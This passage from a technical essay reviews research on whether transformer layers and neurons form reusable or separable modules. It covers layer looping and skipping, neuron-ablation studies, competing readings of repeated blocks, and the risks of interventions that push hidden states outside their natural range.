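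In a rough comparison at equal computation, a looped 4B model with Loop Residuals averaged 45.8% on five harder benchmarks, while an unlooped 8B model with the same kind of further training averaged 42.9%. Sukthanker and Cameron had found no benefit from looping a 4B model, even after fine-tuning on more than 400 million tokens. Zhao and colleagues used a different connection, looped half of the model and probably trained for longer, and it is unclear which of these differences mattered most. Because they trained the weights as well as the connection, their gains show that middle layers can learn to work in a loop, but not that the layers could do so before this training.

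### Training with missing layers

Training can also prepare a model for skipped layers. LayerDrop, a 2019 method by Fan and colleagues, skips whole layers at random during training so that engineers can remove some afterwards. Elhoushi and colleagues' LayerSkip also skips layers at random during training. With it, Llama 2 7B learned to predict text fairly well using only the first half of its layers, but it could not recall most facts that way. A model can therefore learn to cope with missing layers even if the remaining layers don't learn to do all of the missing layers' work.

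Lawson and Aitchison (2025), in *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, tried to train a model to skip the middle layers for tokens that didn't need them. Each layer in the first half computes a non-negative number from the token's hidden state, and the model adds these numbers up. Once the total reaches 1 at layer $l$ of an $L$-layer model, the token skips layers $l$ to $L-l-1$. In a 12-layer model, for example, a token that reaches 1 at layer 4 skips layers 4 to 7 and continues at layer 8. Later tokens cannot attend to it in the layers it skips.

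Lawson and Aitchison trained 12-layer models on about 10 billion tokens of web text. The models skipped almost no layers unless they were penalized for using them. The penalty made them skip more, but they predicted text no better than ordinary models with fewer layers and the same estimated computation. Even that estimate favored the skipping models, because it assumed that every skipped layer saved all of its computation, which the actual software did not achieve. Lawson and Aitchison had chosen the middle layers for skipping because trained models can often lose some of them with little harm. Their result suggests that, at least in small models, this tolerance does not make it easy to save computation by skipping those layers.

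Training a model for one kind of rewiring does not necessarily help with another. Growing a model made whole blocks exchangeable but reversals more harmful, and the fully looped model could reuse its layers but was unusually sensitive to swaps. Repeating blocks of Qwen3-8B produced gains, which suggests that an ordinary model might acquire some of these abilities without being trained for them. But Kapl and colleagues' ordinary 24-layer model gained almost nothing from repeats that helped grown models with the same architecture, so whether a block is reusable has to be measured in each model.

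## What would count as modular, and which readings the evidence can separate

Reusability is only one of the properties people mean when they call a network modular. At least four are worth separating, because a network can have some without the others.

| Property | Meaning | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | Removing a part harms one ability and spares the rest | Remove the part, measure several abilities, and compare with removing a random part of the same size |
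| Reuse | One part does the same job in several tasks | Find the parts that each task needs and check whether they coincide |
| Indivisibility | Half of the part is useless | Remove or repeat the part with one piece left out |
| Common interface | Parts can read one another's output in a new arrangement | Swap, reorder or splice parts without retraining |

Running a block twice requires both a common interface and a block that can use its own output as input, so a failed repeat doesn't show which was missing. In the depth-grown models, blocks can change places even though they may not do separable jobs.

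### Tests that leave the layers in place

Several groups have looked for modules without changing the order of the layers. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched among individual weights. They trained a network, froze it, and then learned a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. Every weight $i$ has a score $l_i$ that sets its probability of staying, which starts at 0.9. Training the mask minimises

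$$\text{error on one task} + \alpha\sum_i l_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets the pressure to delete. A weight should survive only if the task needs it. The researchers can then invert the mask, deleting exactly the surviving weights, to see whether any other task depended on them.

One test of reuse used small networks trained to add two pairs of numbers, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. A network that reused its parts would learn addition only once, but the masks for the two pairs hardly overlapped. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, deleting the weights for the first pair cut accuracy on that pair from 100% to 2% and left the second pair at 100%. The network had learned addition twice, so its parts were separable but not reused.

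Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle to reuse. Before one adder can add both pairs of numbers, other weights must bring both pairs to it in the same format, and ordinary training rarely finds such weights. A transformer applies the same layer to every token, but it doesn't reuse that layer's weights at other depths. If a model needs the same lookup at layer 8 and again at layer 25, it has to store the lookup in both places, unless a loop feeds the intermediate result back to the earlier layer.

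Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, examined the weights of image networks without reference to any task. They divided the neurons into 12 groups and calculated

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections between group $X_i$ and all other neurons, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections attached to the group's neurons. Each term is therefore the share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it. Untrained networks with four hidden layers had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, so on average about 86% of a group's connection strength led outside.

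Training usually lowered the n-cut. A few large weights could produce this effect by chance, so the researchers shuffled each network's weights and clustered the shuffled versions too. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, were more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions. Medium-sized networks were mostly no more clusterable than their shuffled versions unless training included both dropout and the removal of weak weights. An earlier paper on the method, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), cautions that its trained networks were still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

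Clusters of weights need not correspond to abilities, and the method is hard to apply to transformers. The forum post *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* explains that attention connects a variable number of tokens, so the graph has no natural size. The post instead compares hidden states in two of Meta's OPT models on four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. The states were similar across the papers but not across the news articles. The comparison gave no strong evidence for or against modularity, and similar states would not show which weights had produced them.

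Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tested separability in OPT and other models by deleting neurons. To remove the ability to write code, they scored each neuron by

$$\frac{\text{mean absolute activation on code}}{\text{mean absolute activation on general text} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. They deleted the 2% of MLP neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores and repeated this until no neurons were left. Recalculating helps because backup neurons can take over when others disappear. In the OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters, accuracy at predicting code fell by about 35% by the time accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%. Reducing code accuracy by 80% cost about 20% on general text. The two abilities are partly separable, then, but removing most of one noticeably damages the other. Python was harder to separate from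 other programming languages than code was from general text.

Pochinkov and Schoots found that MLP neurons were more specialised than attention neurons in three of the four models they compared, and found no difference in the fourth, Pythia. In OPT-1.3B, deleting MLP neurons created a gap of up to 59.6 points between the losses on code and on general text, while deleting attention neurons created a gap of up to 28.4 points. This pattern broadly fits the finding that one attention head can serve several tasks.

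### Separate neurons in the same layers

Two studies from August 2026 tested newer models and reached conclusions that seem opposed. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each MLP neuron's importance as

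$$\left(z^{\text{original}} - z^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}$$

The first factor is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two questions. The second is how sensitive the model's preference for the right answer is to that neuron. They took the most important 0.1% of neurons for one task, set them to their activations from the alternative question, and measured the loss of accuracy on every other task.

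| Domain of the altered neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain (%) | Loss on tasks in other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Han and colleagues report average losses of 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. The first figure depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 20 of the tasks and 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Some of those tasks are closely related, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. Giving the four domains equal weight reduces the average to about 19%, which is still far above the losses across domains. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average activation gave similar results.

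The important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, although language neurons also appeared in early ones. If the neurons for sums and for emotions are both in layer 48, running that layer twice reruns both sets. A model could therefore have clearly separable abilities that no experiment on whole layers would isolate.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, found modules for languages and code but not for academic subjects. They measured how each MLP neuron's activity was divided among four domains in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and code, 0.65–1.14% of neurons had more than 60% of their activity in one domain. When the domains were four groups of academic subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons passed that threshold, even though a simple classifier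 could identify the subject from the model's internal activity more than 85% of the time.

They then silenced the 2% of neurons most selective for each domain, and subtracted the damage caused by silencing an equal number of random neurons. In Mistral 7B, silencing the Chinese neurons raised the prediction error by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 on English. An increase of 8.58 nats lowers the typical probability of the right token by a factor of more than 5,000. Most of the Spanish and Chinese neurons were in the final layers, so silencing them may have damaged the models' ability to write these languages more than their ability to understand them.

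Armstrong and colleagues' figures show a weaker version of the same pattern for academic subjects, although they describe the damage as flat. Average accuracy fell by 12 to 18 points on the targeted subjects and by 3 to 8 points on the others. These ranges imply that in at least one model the damage on targeted subjects was 3.9 times the damage on the others, although the paper gives 2.4 as the highest ratio. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They also used different methods, with one choosing neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and the other by their activity. Physics and biology questions may also need similar reading and recall, while a sum and a question about someone's feelings need different processing.

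Silencing the code neurons also lowered GSM8K scores by 16 to 24 points compared with silencing random neurons, which suggests that mathematics uses some of the same neurons as code. Judging by the percentages, the test had only 150 questions, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, silencing English or Chinese neurons also lowered scores by 10 points or more, so the effect is less specific to code in that model.

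Evidence for indivisibility is harder to find. In Mistral 7B, silencing only the most selective quarter of the Chinese neurons did 71% as much damage as silencing all of them. This could happen because the neurons form an indivisible module, which would stop working if any quarter were missing, or because they form a loose group in which a few neurons account for most of the effect. Silencing a different quarter would help distinguish the two. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much module boundaries can depend on the analysis. When its method divides the model into ten modules, it finds one for writing in general, but with twenty it finds separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing.

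The components that support a separable ability are not necessarily the best ones to train. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, grouped the components of Llama 2 and two related chat models by the skills they supported. Training only the group linked to a skill gave no clear advantage over training a random group of the same size, and training all the components worked best.

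### Four readings of a successful repeat

Ng's claim that a successful block is a discrete circuit needs its own tests, because separable neurons can exist whether or not there are circuits that fill whole layers. The main alternative is gradual refinement, or iterative inference, in which each layer moves the residual stream a little closer to a good prediction. Rushing and Nanda favour this view, and the tuned lens paper also adopts it.

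Lad and colleagues draw instead on Veit's ensemble of short paths, which treats the prediction as a sum of many largely independent contributions. The fourth reading is disruption, in which an edit helps by weakening a harmful step or changing how the model writes its answer. The forum commenter 4bpp suggested that xlayn's gains came from weakening a harmful step, and Westerhoff and colleagues found that many of the gains from layer programs came from fixing the format of answers.

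Ng states most of the predictions in the first row. The others follow from the readings, though not all of their supporters have stated them.

| Reading | Repeating one layer | Block boundaries | Order of layers in the repeat | Effects on different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete circuits | Little or no gain | Sharp: one layer too few or too many loses the gain | Reversing it removes the gain | Different tasks have different best blocks |
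| Gradual refinement | Small gains from many middle layers | Gradual | Neighbours can change places | Broad gains, largest where the answer is still unsettled |
| Ensemble of short paths | About the same as doubling the layer's output | Mostly absent in the middle | Matters little | Gains only where those layers already favour the right answer |
| Disruption | A gain if the layer takes part in the harmful step | Around the harmful step | Matters little | Gains where the model fails for a removable reason, such as answer format |

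Results from repeating single layers count against the strict circuit reading. Repeating layer 33 alone produced most of the emotion gain in Ng's experiments with Qwen3.5-27B, and Chen and colleagues found that, in ordinary models, repeating each layer separately worked about as well as repeating a whole block. The other three readings are compatible with these results. Sharp boundaries in the maps also do little to separate the readings, because a harmful step can have sharp edges too.

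A better way to separate the ensemble reading from the refinement reading is to measure the change a block adds on its second pass. If the layers contribute independently, this change should be nearly the same as the first, and doubling the first change should work as well as running the block twice. A refining block should add less the second time, because less remains to correct. A circuit that needed its own earlier output should add something new, as the reader in the three-coordinate example does when it receives the writer's result.

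In the simplest version of refinement, a block always moves the stream a fixed fraction of the way to some target. This also yields a prediction about damping. The table shows the stream's final distance from the target as a share of its starting distance.

| Fraction moved in one pass | One normal pass | Two full passes | Two half-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 (overshoots) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

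If each pass covers half the distance, full repetition should help and damped repetition should do slightly worse than a normal pass. Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Damped repetition does best if the block overshoots its target, as in the second row. Patrawala and colleagues' finding that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other is consistent with overshooting, but doesn't establish that whole blocks overshoot. The later layers also complicate the prediction, because they adapted to a single normal pass.

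To test whether repeating a block helps merely by disrupting the model, researchers can disturb the same layers in other ways. If skipping the block or adding noise works as well as repeating it, the repeat probably adds no useful processing. Lys and colleagues' noise control is evidence against disruption in the Gemma models, but Westerhoff and colleagues' results with a corrected prompt are evidence for it in many altered routes, so the reported improvements may not all have the same explanation.

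### States that training never produced

All these predictions assume that an altered model still works much as the original does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) questions this assumption for experiments that edit hidden states. In its simplest example, states have two coordinates, and all natural states of one class lie within a circle of radius $r$. Two of these states are at $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ from the centre. Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives $(r, r)$, which is $1.41r$ from the centre and therefore a state the model never produces naturally. The paper also examines three common editing methods on real models and finds that all of them move hidden states away from the natural distribution.

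Some departures are harmless. If the next computation multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ changes nothing, because

$$W(h+v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

Grant and colleagues call other departures pernicious. These activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, which can produce exactly the behaviour that the experimenter expected. An edit can also cause changes that the chosen test does not detect. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim. The pathway that produced a result matters to someone who claims to have found a reasoning circuit, but it may not matter to an engineer who only wants higher scores.

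Rearranged layers receive unfamiliar input too, so a failed repeat doesn't necessarily mean that the block has no reusable function. Running layers 13 to 19 of Qwen3-8B twice seriously harmed the model's performance at full strength but not when damped, so the harm came at least partly from the size of the change. Nor does a successful repeat necessarily show what the block does in normal use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that real networks provide no ground truth about which interventions succeed for the right reason.

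**Matched controls** address part of the problem by disturbing the model equally without the proposed content. Lys and colleagues used noise for this, and Armstrong and colleagues used random neurons. Random noise is an imperfect match because later layers may be less sensitive to random directions than to directions the model uses. A stricter control would add the change from the block's second pass on an unrelated question, which would have a realistic direction and size but the wrong content.

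**Graded interventions** vary the strength of the edit. For a repeated block, researchers could add only a fraction $\lambda$ of the second pass:

$$x + G(x) + \lambda\,G(x + G(x))$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the normal model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives naive repetition. If the second pass supplies useful content, part of the gain should usually appear at small values of $\lambda$, where the later layers still receive nearly normal input. A gain that appeared only near $\lambda = 1$ would suggest that an unfamiliar pathway may be responsible. A smooth rise would not rule out disruption, since slightly weakening a harmful step could also help slightly.

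The most specific reply is to trace what information moved. Merullo and colleagues did this for attention heads when they checked that changing one group of heads redirected the attention of another. For a repeated block, researchers could take the change made by the second pass on one question and apply it to another question with a different intermediate result. If the change carries the result of 7 + 5 into a question that needs 7 + 6, the answer should shift by exactly one. That shift would show that the block can supply the result on a second pass. To show that the model normally uses the block this way, researchers would also have to find the same information reaching the same later components in an unaltered run, and show that blocking it there changes the answer.
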